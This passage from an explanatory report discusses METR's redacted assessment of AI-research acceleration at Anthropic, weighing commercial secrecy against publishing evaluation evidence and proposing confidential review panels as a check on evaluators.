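Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish, the co-founder who responded publicly to the assessment, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

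The argument is reasonable for a technique that rivals could copy. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to keep a valuable technique secret even if publishing it were harmless, and outsiders can't tell whether commercial or safety concerns justified a particular redaction. Some of the evidence might also have helped critics of the company without helping its competitors. METR could judge such cases because it saw the full text, so its right to say whether it agrees with a redaction is useful.

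McCandlish said that the assessment had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR's embedded team has stronger rights, but it's uncertain how much less of the November report would have been redacted under them. The permitted redactions cover only some details of model architecture, yet Anthropic also regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

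### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had argued for much more openness six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her own views rather than METR's. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She argues that outside evaluators should instead investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can, as scientists do.

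Cotra expects that publishing the evidence would let developers learn enough about each other's safety methods to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than employees do from moving fast, could form their own views. People could also evaluate the evaluators. A careless or overly friendly evaluator can produce a confident verdict as easily as a good one can, but it would have more trouble producing evidence that survives expert criticism.

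The last point resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, where auditors knew that somebody might repeat their readings. If nobody outside can see an AI evaluator's evidence, the evaluator faces no such check, and even a careful one may miss its own mistakes. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. Her own team published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

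She and McCandlish disagree less than they may seem to. Her clearest example of useful sharing is how a developer trains a model to be safe or monitors its agents, and a rival that copied those methods would become safer. McCandlish was defending secrecy about methods that speed up AI research. Deciding what to share is hard when the same evidence shows both how fast risk is growing and how to speed up research, as often happens in an assessment of acceleration.

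### What reaches the developer

Anthropic had the full 100 pages, so redacting the public report withheld nothing from it. Its staff could compare METR's analysis of bottlenecks with their own. The companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* also received private reports, regardless of what they later allowed METR to publish. An outside evaluation can therefore complement a developer's own knowledge even if the public learns almost nothing from it.

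Secrecy may also help the developer learn. If Anthropic had been unable to redact anything, it might have refused to show METR its most sensitive data, leaving METR with less to analyse. A developer that fears publication also has reason to limit interviews or choose a narrow question. A broad right to redact can therefore improve the private report while making the public version worse.

Over time, though, redaction may also lead a developer to do less of its own testing. Under the earlier model of free-riding and discipline, the developer's staff would test less if embarrassing details stayed private, because the developer would lose less when an outsider found a flaw first. METR's freedom to publish its main conclusions limits this effect, because a bad verdict can hurt a developer even if the evidence is redacted.

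Other developers lose more directly when a report on one company's monitoring stays private, because they never see findings that could help them fix the same weakness. They also can't correct mistakes in the report, so the company that received it may act on bad advice.

A developer that does not want to publish a full report could still share the unredacted version with a few outside readers. These could be UK AISI and US CAISI, which already handle sensitive material, or a panel of scientists bound by a confidentiality agreement. They could check whether the evidence supports the conclusions without giving competitors useful details. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full METR report. Even a small panel would be a check on the evaluator, as long as the developer did not choose its members.
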